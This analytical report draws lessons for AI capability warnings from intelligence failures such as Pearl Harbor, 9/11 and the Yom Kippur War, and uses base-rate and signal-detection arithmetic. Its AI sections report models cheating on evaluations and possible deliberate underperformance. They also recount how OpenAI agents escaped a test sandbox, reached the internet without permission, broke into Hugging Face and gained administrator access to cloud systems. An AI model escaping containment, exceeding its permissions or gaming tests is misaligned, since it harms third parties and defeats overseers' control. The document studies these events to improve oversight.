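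They also seem to have expected Washington to send a tactical warning if Hawaii became a target. Washington thought it had already put Hawaii on alert. Admiral Turner, who drafted the Navy's message, expected Kimmel to send his carriers to sea and bring ships and anti-aircraft guns to a high state of readiness. He had not spelled this out, because the Navy liked to give commanders broad discretion. The message called for a "defensive deployment", a term another admiral in Hawaii could not remember seeing before. Kimmel took it to mean continuing the patrols he had already begun, and he kept his ships in port without asking Stark what he had meant. Stark did not ask him to report what he had done.

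Short's reply to Washington covered sabotage but not reconnaissance, and apparently nobody there noticed the omission. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel assumed that the Army would alert its radar, guns and fighters. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling included among the sources of surprise dangers "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of".

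A last chance came on the morning of the attack, when an intercepted message suggested that Japan would act at 1 p.m. Washington time. Stark hesitated to pass it on because he thought the Pacific bases were already alert and did not want to confuse them. General George Marshall, the head of the Army, sent a warning, but the Army could not reach its radio station in Hawaii, and the officer in charge did not tell Marshall.

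### The summer of 2001

The United States created the CIA after the war largely so that one organisation would bring such pieces together. In 2001 US agencies again had several pieces and failed to combine them. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo about an "inordinate number" of people of interest at flight schools in Arizona. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the headquarters managers it was addressed to did not see it until after the attacks. The CIA had learnt by March 2000 that a known al-Qaeda operative had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI began looking for him and a second operative only in late August 2001, and both took part in the hijackings.

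On August 6, 2001, President George W. Bush's daily intelligence brief included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, but gave no date or specific plot. Most of the other threat reports that summer pointed to attacks overseas. The 9/11 Commission found no sign that the president and his top advisers again discussed a possible attack inside the country before September 11.

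The memo concerned flight training, the operatives were already in the country, and the brief described an intention to attack it. They would have been more alarming together than apart, but no one connected them. The CIA's existence had not solved the problem, because the FBI held some of the information and the two agencies did not share enough.

Jen Easterly, who led the US cyber defence agency CISA until 2025, sees the same pattern in recent AI incidents. In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), she proposes a government council that would meet weekly to bring the signals together.

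### Hindsight and the demand for certainty

After an attack, it is easy to pick out the few items that fit it from a huge number of reports. The Central Intelligence Group conceded in its review that these items seemed much more important in hindsight. Many witnesses had told Congress that only a very small share of the information pointed to Pearl Harbor, and some important messages were not translated until after the attack. The investigators also doubted that Kimmel and Short would have acted differently even if they had received everything.

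How worrying a set of signals is depends partly on whether they are independent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, includes this among the factors an analyst must weigh when deciding whether to warn now or wait. Suppose an officer in late 1941 gave an attack on Hawaii a 5% chance, then saw three signals, each twice as likely if Japan was targeting Hawaii than if it was not. If the signals were independent, the odds would rise eightfold, from 1 in 19 to 8 in 19, which is a probability of about 30%. If all three came from the same general preparations for war, they would count as one signal, and the probability would be about 10%. The officer in this invented example could not have predicted the attack in either case.

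Yet even a 10% chance of losing the fleet would have justified some precautions. The Department of Defense reached roughly this conclusion in 1995, finding that the two commanders had enough information to be more vigilant, though a different response might only have reduced the losses. Kimmel lacked the aircraft for continuous patrols in every direction, but he could have used cruisers and destroyers as lookouts. It is therefore fairer to fault the commanders for preparing too little for a plausible attack than for failing to foresee it.

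Hindsight affects testimony as well. *Critical Period*, part of the Army's inquiry, describes a "startling" contrast between what many officials wrote about an air attack before December 7 and what they wrote afterwards. In January 1941 the secretary of the Navy had ranked bombing from the air as the most likely danger. Turner later testified that he had expected some kind of attack on Hawaii when he drafted the war warning, although he left Hawaii out of it. Stark testified that he and his advisers generally had not expected one. Records made before the event are better evidence of what people believed than later testimony.

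Some analysts doubt that noise was the main problem. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor Estimating*, blames a faulty national stereotype for the failure to foresee the attack. Both explanations can be true, because an officer who thinks an enemy is incapable of an attack will treat signs of one as noise.

Copple argues against the idea that a clear warning will arrive in time. She describes a meeting at which US military planners spent more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" and disagreed more at the end than at the start. A warning can fail when nobody collects the evidence, when analysts misread it, when leaders decide not to act, or when they act wrongly. Copple argues that Kimmel and Short, the US commanders at Pearl Harbor in 1941, had ample warning but waited for something clearer, and that military plans should be based on ambiguous warning.

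Even accurate warnings don't persuade everyone. American and British intelligence services warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, but Germany and France were still caught off guard because they did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious.

Copple's argument doesn't show how often a government that acted on ambiguous warnings would have acted needlessly, because her two main cases, Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War, both ended in an attack. The argument is strongest for precautions with little downside. In Hawaii, the Army could easily have moved its anti-aircraft ammunition closer to the guns, whether or not an attack was coming.

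### Noise in tests of AI models

An AI developer faces a similar sorting problem, because its test results can hide a dangerous ability or suggest one that isn't there. One cause is saturation, where the best models solve nearly every task in a benchmark. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). On such a test, a model that can do a day's work would score nearly the same as one that can do a week's work, so a jump from one to the other would barely show. METR was still reporting measurement problems in November 2026.

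Small samples also make real warnings harder to recognize. Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's six longest hacking tasks. If those were a random sample of such tasks, the model's true success rate could still be as low as about 61%, because a model with that rate would solve all six about one time in twenty (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). The result also gives no upper limit on the length of task the model could manage.

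*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from August 2026, makes a more basic objection to trend lines, arguing that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. A small increase in score could reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. If this is right, a statement such as "seven months ahead of trend" depends on an assumption about how scores relate to ability. Time horizons partly avoid the problem because their unit is human working time. Reporting that a model is the first to complete a particular attack avoids it entirely.

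A low score may also mean that the testers did not draw out an ability the model has. A model trained to refuse hacking requests can score badly on a hacking test without being bad at hacking. To estimate the most its models could do, OpenAI (2026) ran a hacking benchmark on versions that refused less often and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. Limited computing time or poor tools can also hide an ability.

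Faulty test settings can make a score meaningless. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and it set off a security alert when it wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The score would have shown only a failure, and the more important evidence about the model was in the security logs.

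Cheating usually makes a score too high, because a tester may count a stolen answer as a solved problem. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating, but treats the monitor's count as a minimum because it can miss some cases.

Because models can often distinguish tests from real use, good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A model could even do badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though the review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the tests made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. METR expected extending this approach to more capable models to take considerable work.

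Apart from cheating, most of these problems make a model look weaker than it is. Developers should therefore be more suspicious of surprisingly low scores than they probably are now, especially when an earlier model did well on related tasks.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The models were trying to solve ExploitGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, and searched for the answers. They used a previously unknown flaw to escape the test environment, reached the internet and found solutions in Hugging Face's database.

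OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* together give this sequence:

- Late May: an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board inside the company's systems, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
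- June 27: a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decided not to stop the evaluation.
- July 11: the models broke into Hugging Face, which shut them out two days later.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement.
- July 19: agents took control of a machine beneath OpenAI's own test environment, and went on to gain administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure.
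- July 21: OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible.

OpenAI's security team found the activity in its own systems, but by the time it contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun to reconstruct it. The delay mattered because agents were still breaking into OpenAI's systems three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

The June alert was easy to dismiss because OpenAI had told the models to hack. Staff would expect suspicious network activity during a hacking test that was going well, so the alert did little to distinguish a normal test from a dangerous one. The officer who mistook Japanese planes for American bombers had similarly interpreted a signal as something he already expected. The May observations were more informative because the agents had no permission to use the internet. It is unclear whether the staff who handled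 the June alert knew about the May observations.

OpenAI wrote that some early signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". Judging the June decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Even so, pausing the evaluation to check where the agents could go would have been a modest precaution, given what another team had seen a month before.

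The intrusion was also evidence of what the models could do. OpenAI concluded that the hacking skills AISI had measured on simulated networks carried over to real systems, and that models could find new routes of attack without seeing the source code, neither of which a benchmark score could have shown. During one training run, agents had increasingly learnt to exploit their surroundings when their normal tools failed, and some had earned rewards for it. The evidence was spread across training records, test results and security alerts, which different teams in a large company would usually handle.

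### What a developer can do about it

The first remedy is to combine tests that can fail for different reasons. Five hacking benchmarks that use the same tools and limits on computing time are close to one piece of evidence, like the three related signals in the Pearl Harbor example. Agreement between a benchmark, a simulated network attack and an outside tester's results on real software is stronger evidence than agreement between five such benchmarks. If two results share data, the developer should say so, or an official may count the same evidence twice.

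Before the test, the developer should also write down what score it expects and what score would count as a jump. Otherwise, people can easily convince themselves afterwards that they expected a surprising result. The developer should then plot the result against those of earlier models and mark any test on which the best models already score close to the maximum, since a flat line there may only reflect the test's ceiling.

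One person should be responsible for putting all the evidence together. The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946) called for centralised authority over intelligence and a clear allocation of responsibility. It also said that officials who were unsure whether to pass information to outposts should send it, and that senior officials should take nothing for granted when alerting subordinates. An AI company could give one named person access to test results, training records and security alerts. It could also log who has seen each important finding, because in 1941 there was often no way to establish whether a particular official had read a particular Magic message.

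Centralising the work has limits. The committee warned that no system could make up for a lack of alertness and imagination, and one person can misread the evidence as easily as a team can. Colleagues therefore need a way to challenge that person's reading, and the person needs enough authority to act. At OpenAI in June, that person would have needed to see the May observations beside the new alert and be able to halt the evaluation while someone investigated.

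## Why do experts and officials explain warnings away?

Giving one group all the evidence doesn't ensure that they will believe it. By early October 1973, Israel's military intelligence directorate knew that Egyptian and Syrian troops were massing at the front lines, and foreign services and the king of Jordan had warned Israel. The directorate's chiefs explained nearly all of this away until the morning of October 6, Yom Kippur, when Egypt and Syria attacked. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

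### The conception

Israel had held the Sinai Peninsula, up to the Suez Canal, and the Golan Heights since its 1967 war with its Arab neighbours. It guarded both with a small regular army and relied on calling up reserves before any major war. Copple writes that Israel expected 48 hours of clear warning.

Israeli intelligence based its estimates on an assumption that became known as "the conception". The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the failure, described it as the belief that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, especially at the main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. The conception had some basis, because Egyptian military doctrine called for opening a war with a bombing campaign. But Egypt had quietly dropped that plan and now intended to cross the canal under cover of anti-aircraft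 missiles and hold a strip of land about 10 kilometres deep.

The conception had doubters before the war. In late 1972, sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. According to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, told ministers that the chance of a canal crossing was "close to zero". David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, accepted the estimate but wanted to prepare anyway. Several ministers objected to relying so much on logic, and Prime Minister Golda Meir said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might". Zeira's estimate seemed correct when Sadat did not attack at that time.

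### The alarm of May 1973

In the spring there were new reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May. In the usual account, given in QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), Elazar and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan prepared the army for war, with a costly partial call-up of reserves, while Zeira said that the Arabs knew they were not ready. No attack came, insiders praised Zeira for staying calm, and neither Elazar nor Dayan readily challenged him again. Zeira was right that Egypt would not attack but wrong about the reason, because Sadat had meant to attack and held off when Syria asked for time to absorb new Soviet weapons.

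*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses minutes from the time to dispute much of this. It argues that Israeli leaders did not think war was imminent that spring, and that the army called up reservists for an Independence Day parade. The main evidence that the false alarm weakened Elazar seems to come from later recollection. In a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts cites a 1977 personal communication from another scholar, who said Elazar had complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. The minutes are better evidence of what leaders thought in May, but they don't rule out that Elazar felt discredited by October.

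The 2013 article also reports that Mirage aircraft from Libya and Hunters from Iraq had arrived in Egypt in April, which met the conception's condition for war. The government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. Military intelligence had stated what would prove its assumption wrong, and that had happened, yet its estimates in October still relied on the assumption.

### The signs of autumn

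Israel received 11 war warnings from foreign intelligence sources in September. On September 25, King Hussein of Jordan flew in secretly to tell Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Egypt announced a military exercise at the canal for October 1 to 7, and convoys began arriving there every night.

By 1973, Egypt had held military exercises every year since the late 1960s so that Israeli analysts would get used to seeing its troops gather. It also called up reservists, then announced on October 4 that it had released 20,000 of them. The analysts concluded that Egypt was holding another exercise and that Syria was deploying defensively, though the commission of inquiry found that the size of the forces was unprecedented. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that one intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack.

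Good sources inside the Egyptian army would not necessarily have helped. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* reports that two days before the attack, at least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know it was coming. Most of them would have said, and believed, that they were on an exercise.

The day before the war, Zeira received a report that Soviet nationals were leaving the area because an attack was coming. Gross writes in *Declassified* that Zeira told nobody for more than ten hours. By then, five of the directorate's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the official estimate was still "low probability", and the leaders who received it did not know what the analysts thought.

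Elazar was less sure. The Australian Jewish News' *'Wrong assessments'* quotes his warning that "we don't have sufficient proof that they don't intend to attack". He put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front. But he and Dayan misjudged how long the front could hold without reserves, according to INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*.

### The source in London

A warning from one man, Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian close to Sadat, finally changed the estimate. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, had gone to London to meet him, and Meir's military secretary woke her with Marwan's warning at 3:50 a.m. on October 6. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* contains a translation of Zamir's full report. Marwan put the chance of an attack that day at 99%, allowing a 1% chance that Sadat would change his mind. He described the bridges Egypt would build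 across the canal and gave details that Israel could check, such as airliners that had flown empty from London and Munich to Libya instead of carrying their passengers to Cairo.

He also mentioned that the Egyptians were surprised by Israel's lack of response. They thought Israel was either confident it could destroy their army or did not understand how serious the situation was.

According to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*, the report moved the estimate from "low probability" to near certainty. A specific account from a trusted source had persuaded officials when weeks of troop movements had not, but it left them almost no time to act. At about 4:30 a.m., Zeira told the army to expect war at 6 p.m., but it began at about 2 p.m. Meir ordered a full mobilisation that morning but rejected Elazar's proposal for a pre-emptive air strike because of the diplomatic risk.

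### What the Agranat Commission found

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Analysts clung to the conception after it was obsolete, they explained away the reports that contradicted it, and Zeira promised the army, without grounds, enough warning to call up the reserves in an orderly way. The army trusted this promise so completely that it never made a detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack on both fronts with regular troops alone.

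The commission found that Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week and a large one by the morning of October 5, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. By that standard, the full alert of the forces facing Israel was enough reason to act, even if he could not win the argument with Zeira.

The commission called for the removal of Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's deputy for research. It found that Dayan had not been obliged to go beyond his advisers' recommendations, and it praised Meir's decision to mobilise. JTA's *Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment* records that critics thought the commission had let the politicians off. They had a point about Dayan, because ministers had questioned the logic of the estimate in 1972. Shai (2020), in *Golda Meir*, argues that Meir, who had no military expertise, asked questions that exposed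 the gaps in Israel's deterrence and early warning, and that the experts around her failed to pursue them.

### The biases, and how they could affect a capability warning

Richards Heuer tried to explain such errors with findings from cognitive psychology. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. In the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, he compares an analyst's mind-set to a lens that resists change once it has formed. People who often connect the same facts come to see that familiar connection as the obvious one.

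Anchoring means starting from a familiar figure and adjusting it too little. An official anchored on AISI's first estimate, that hacking time horizons double every eight months, would expect them to grow 2.8-fold in a year. AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months implies 5.9-fold growth. If the official adjusts only halfway, to about 6.3 months, the expected growth is 3.7-fold, and a warning about the next model will again look exaggerated.

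Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already thinks and to give it too much weight. People who doubted Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview could cite its meagre results on curl, and people who believed it could cite the thousands of flaws the model found elsewhere. Both groups could easily feel that the evidence supported them, but neither result did much to show whether the model was better than its predecessors at finding flaws.

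Zeira judged that an attack would be illogical because he assumed that Sadat reasoned as an Israeli general would. Analysts call this mirror-imaging. Egypt could not have won an all-out war, but Sadat wanted to break a diplomatic stalemate, and seizing a strip of the canal's east bank might be enough to do that. An official could make the same mistake about an AI company by assuming that nobody who thought a model dangerous would sell a version of it. The official would then take the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 as proof that the April warning was marketing. But a company might release a version of a model it thinks dangerous because it trusts its safeguards or expects rivals to have the same ability within weeks.

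Deference to the prevailing view can hide disagreement from the people who most need to hear it. Only one body in Israel produced intelligence estimates, so Meir had no second estimate to compare with Zeira's. *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official Pentagon history by the OSD Historical Office, records that she had worried for months about an attack and that Dayan and Zeira had reassured her. If three US agencies with no testers of their own relied on the same CAISI assessment to tell the White House that a new model was unremarkable, an adviser would mistake one opinion for three, and a specialist who disagreed would seem to be contradicting everybody.

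In *Individual Reasoning*, a chapter of a National Research Council study, Spellman (2011) concludes that most of these errors occur in experts as well as novices and resist attempts to remove them. Some shrink when people see frequencies, such as "one in ten", instead of probabilities.

### Betts and the limits of reorganisation

Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable and that reorganisation can't prevent them. The evidence is ambiguous, people are ambivalent about what it means, and reforms made after one failure decay before the next. He thought the major failures came mainly from leaders' psychology, because leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982) extended the argument to several mid-century cases, including Stalin's refusal to believe that Germany would invade in 1941.

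The footnotes to *Analysis, War, and Decision* give two examples of the limits of intelligence reform. After Israel failed to foresee the October 1973 war, reformers' proposals included a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. The United States already had an equivalent of each or had tried one, and US intelligence had missed the war too. A reform that corrects one error can also cause the opposite one. In the 1974 Cyprus crisis, US decision makers relied too much on the latest raw reports and too little on finished analysis. In October 1973, the mistake was to disregard raw warnings because the finished analysis contradicted them. A rule favouring either kind of report would have made one of these failures worse.

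He was also sceptical of most other remedies, because leaders lack the time for some and others create new problems. For example, a leader who hears several experts argue still has to decide who is right, despite not being an expert.

Erik Dahl, another scholar of surprise attacks, blames poor intelligence more than leaders. According to Air University Press, he argues that defenders stop attacks when intelligence gives precise tactical warning and decision makers are receptive to it. The London report fits his view. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly objects that his cases are not comparable, because military commanders are used to acting under uncertainty and officials who receive terrorism warnings may not be.

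Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott accept that psychology matters but think that individuals differ a great deal. Their work, reviewed in ISSF's *Roundtable 10-15*, emphasises a leader's narcissism and need for closure (discomfort with leaving a question open). Bar-Joseph has also argued, according to INSS's *Sudden Attack*, that warning failures often begin with deliberate acts by intelligence chiefs. Zeira's ten-hour delay is the kind of act he means. If they are right, choosing different people would help more than restructuring the organisation.

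Calling failures "inevitable" means that some will always happen, not that their number is fixed. Betts favoured small reforms over sweeping ones, according to FAS's *In Print* (2007). The mobilisation that the Agranat Commission wanted would have worked even if Zeira had never changed his mind. Betts's argument is therefore stronger against reforms meant to make leaders believe the right thing than against precautions that don't depend on belief.

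### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known structured remedy is Heuer's own. Analysts usually pick the answer that seems likeliest, check whether the evidence fits it, and stop if it does. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, another chapter of his book, Heuer objects that the same evidence often fits other answers just as well. He proposes eight steps:

1. List every reasonable hypothesis, with help from colleagues who see the problem differently. Keep any that is merely unproven. Deception belongs on the list even without evidence for it, because a good deception leaves little.
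2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that ought to have happened but hasn't.
3. Draw a grid with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark how well it fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary and delete evidence that fits all of them equally. A fever shows that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness it is.
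5. Go down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The likeliest is usually the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most in its favour.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few decisive items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, and not only the favourite.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

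A simplified grid for October 5, 1973, might look like this:

| Evidence | Planned attack | Exercise in Egypt, defence in Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly convoys to the canal | Fits | Fits |
| Forces of unprecedented size | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Announced release of 20,000 reservists | Fits if it is a deception | Fits |
| Soviet nationals leaving | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Assumption that Egypt needs more air power | Does not fit | Fits |

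Only the last row counts heavily against an attack, and it is an assumption. At step 6 an analyst would have had to ask whether it was still true, and would have considered the aircraft from Libya and Iraq. But this grid was made with hindsight. Sadat had expelled Soviet military experts the year before, so Zeira's staff could have attributed the Soviet departures to a quarrel with Moscow. They could then have marked that row "fits" in both columns.

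### Do the remedies work?

Heuer called his method "proven", but the experiments are much less encouraging. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner, Adelman and colleagues asked 24 people to judge what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The method reduced confirmation bias only among those with no professional experience of analysis.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, tested 50 working intelligence analysts on a problem with known correct probabilities. One group used Heuer's method, in which it had just been trained, and the other used any approach it liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) also reported on 50 analysts, some of whom had been trained in the method but did not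 follow all of its steps. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have made judgements less consistent. The two papers share authors and possibly participants, so their results shouldn't be counted as independent.

A likely weakness of a simple grid is that it can discard useful evidence. Suppose three independent pieces of evidence are each three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Because each could also appear without an attack, an analyst might mark all three "fits" in both columns and delete them at step 4, even though together they should multiply the odds of an attack by 27. Heuer allows analysts to enter probabilities instead of marks, which avoids this problem but takes more work.

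A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that a person who really disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than someone playing the part. Colleagues can easily discount an objection they know was assigned. Israel's military intelligence set up a devil's advocate office after 1973, but Hamas still surprised the country in October 2023. As Copple recounts, intelligence officers had seen the attack plan more than a year earlier and dismissed it as "totally imaginative".

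Red teams go further by playing the opponent or attacking a plan in detail. Controlled tests of them seem to be rare, and one historical example is discouraging. Before 1941, the red team in US naval war games played Japan and opened with a carrier attack on Pearl Harbor, but the fleet was still unprepared when Japan did the same in 1941.

Simpler measures have done better. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that, over four years of forecasting tournaments, less than an hour of training made forecasters 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones. Mandel and colleagues cut the average error in their analysts' probabilities by 61% using arithmetic alone. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then combined them across analysts. The simplest way to make that adjustment is to divide each probability by the total. If an analyst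 gives three rival explanations 60%, 40% and 30%, the total is 130%, and dividing each by 1.3 gives about 46%, 31% and 23%.

### Bias inside the company

AI companies can make all of these mistakes before a warning reaches anyone. Their staff know their models best, as Zeira's analysts knew the Egyptian army best, and outsiders can't easily check them.

People who use an AI system every day can badly misjudge how much it helps them. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed they had been 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. But developers should still be wary of basing a warning on their staff's impressions of how much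 more a new model can do.

Employees may also share one view of the future. Many people join a frontier developer because they expect AI to transform the world soon, and many own shares that will gain value if it does. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence, though they may be right, as Anthropic was when it predicted that rivals would soon match Mythos Preview. If every employee overestimates a jump by three months for the same reason, averaging a hundred of their estimates removes their individual errors but not the shared one. Only people whose errors have different causes, such as outside testers or sceptical security researchers, can correct the shared error.

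AI companies aren't always biased towards alarm. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff saw suspicious activity but accepted an innocent explanation and let the hacking evaluation continue, even though they believed in powerful AI.

A developer can borrow the useful parts of Heuer's method without filling in a grid. Suppose a model completes a simulated attack that no earlier model has finished. Its abilities may have jumped, but it may also have had more computing time, better tools, a leaked solution or good luck. To check, the company can give an older model the same time and tools, search the logs for copied answers, repeat the test and try an unpublished one. Before anyone discusses the results, staff and outside testers should each write down how likely they think a real jump is. Meir never learnt that most of Zeira's senior analysts disagreed with the estimate she was given,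 so the company should give officials the full range of answers and the names of dissenters willing to be contacted.

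## How sure should a developer be before it warns, and what do false alarms cost?

Once its staff have written down how likely they think a jump is, a developer has to decide whether that likelihood justifies a warning. It may warn too late if it waits for certainty, but if it warns on weak evidence, most of its warnings will be wrong and officials may stop listening. Much of the best evidence on this trade-off comes from weather services, which issue thousands of warnings and usually learn within hours whether they were right.

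### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any warning system can produce four outcomes. A hit is a warning followed by the event, a miss is an event without a warning, a false alarm is a warning without an event, and correct silence is the absence of both. Signal detection theory describes how these outcomes depend on each other.

Brooks and Correia, in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, explain the theory using the example of a forecaster who scores each storm on the strength of the evidence that it will produce a tornado. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to score higher than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap. The forecaster warns about every storm that scores above some threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

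The gap between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations, is called *d*′. It depends on the quality of the science and technology, whereas the threshold is a choice about which error to prefer. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold *t* standard deviations above the average of the harmless group gives a hit rate of Φ(*d*′ − *t*) and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−*t*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. For an invented test of AI models with a *d*′ of 2.56, the trade-off looks like this:

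| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low (*t* = 0.92) | 95% | 18% |
| Middle (*t* = 1.28) | 90% | 10% |
| High (*t* = 1.64) | 82% | 5% |

The US National Weather Service seems to have raised its threshold for tornado warnings in 2012. A tornado had killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, the year before, and reviews of that season's tornadoes called for fewer false alarms. Forecasters began issuing fewer and shorter warnings. False alarms became less common, but the share of tornadoes with a warning in advance fell from 70% in 2011 to 50% in 2016. Brooks and Correia found that the forecasters' overall skill had stayed about the same. They estimate that, at the skill level just before the change, reducing the share of warnings that were false by one percentage point lowered the share of tornadoes detected by about two points.

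The Service had done much better in the 1990s, when it detected far more tornadoes with little change in the share of false alarms. Part of that gain came from a lower threshold, but part probably came from new radar that made tornadoes easier to recognise. An AI developer that wants fewer false alarms without more misses likewise needs better tests, because changing the threshold only trades one error for the other.

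### When acting is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would avoid a loss *L* if the danger is real, which has probability *p*. Someone who acts pays *C* either way. Someone who doesn't act loses nothing if the danger is unreal and *L* if it is real, an average loss of *pL*. Acting is therefore worthwhile when *C* < *pL*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

A precaution that costs $1 million and would avoid a $20 million loss is worth taking if the danger is more than 5% likely. This threshold depends on the loss the precaution would avoid, which may be much smaller than the total harm. If the precaution would prevent only half of the $20 million loss, the threshold doubles to 10%. If officials can do nothing useful, the precaution isn't worth its cost, however likely the danger is.

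Under this rule, when precautions cost much less than the loss, most of them should turn out to be unnecessary. Someone who acts at exactly 5% will be wrong 19 times out of 20 and still break even, so a high share of false alarms doesn't show that a warning system is bad.

False alarms may also damage the sender's credibility. If each one does lasting damage worth *F*, acting costs *C* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and the threshold rises to (*C* + *F*)/(*L* + *F*). If *F* is $2 million, the 5% threshold in the example rises to about 14%. The case for holding back depends heavily on the size of *F*, which researchers who study warning fatigue have tried to measure.

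A company's threshold may also be higher than the public's, because the company bears most of the cost of delaying a release, while an attack would mainly harm other people. If the company would bear only a tenth of the loss from an attack, its threshold is ten times as high as the one that would be best for everyone.

### What a positive test means

As a hypothetical example, suppose that one new model in 20 has made a dangerous jump, and that a test flags 90% of the models that have and 10% of those that haven't. Among 1,000 models, the test would correctly flag 45 of the 50 that have made the jump, but it would also raise false alarms for 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or 32%, would have made the jump.

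The test flags 10% of harmless models, which is its false-alarm rate, but 68% of its alarms are false. Meteorologists use the second measure when they say that about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

If the 140 flagged models take a second test that is equally accurate and fully independent of the first, it flags about 40 of the 45 real jumps and about 10 of the 95 false alarms. A model that both tests flag has an 81% chance of having jumped. Each positive result multiplies the odds of a jump by nine, from 1:19 to 9:19 and then to 81:19.

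The chance that a positive test result reflects a real jump depends as much on how often models make jumps as on the test itself. If only one model in 100 makes a jump, a single positive result means an 8% chance that the tested model has made one. If one in five does, the chance is 69%. A developer and an official who agree about the test can therefore still honestly disagree about the danger if they have different estimates of how often jumps happen.

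Two tests that share tools or data provide less evidence than two independent ones. Suppose half the time the second test repeats the first result, right or wrong, and is independent the rest of the time. It would then flag 95% of the real cases that the first test flagged and 55% of the false ones. After two positive results, the probability of a real case would be about 45%, instead of the 81% for independent tests.

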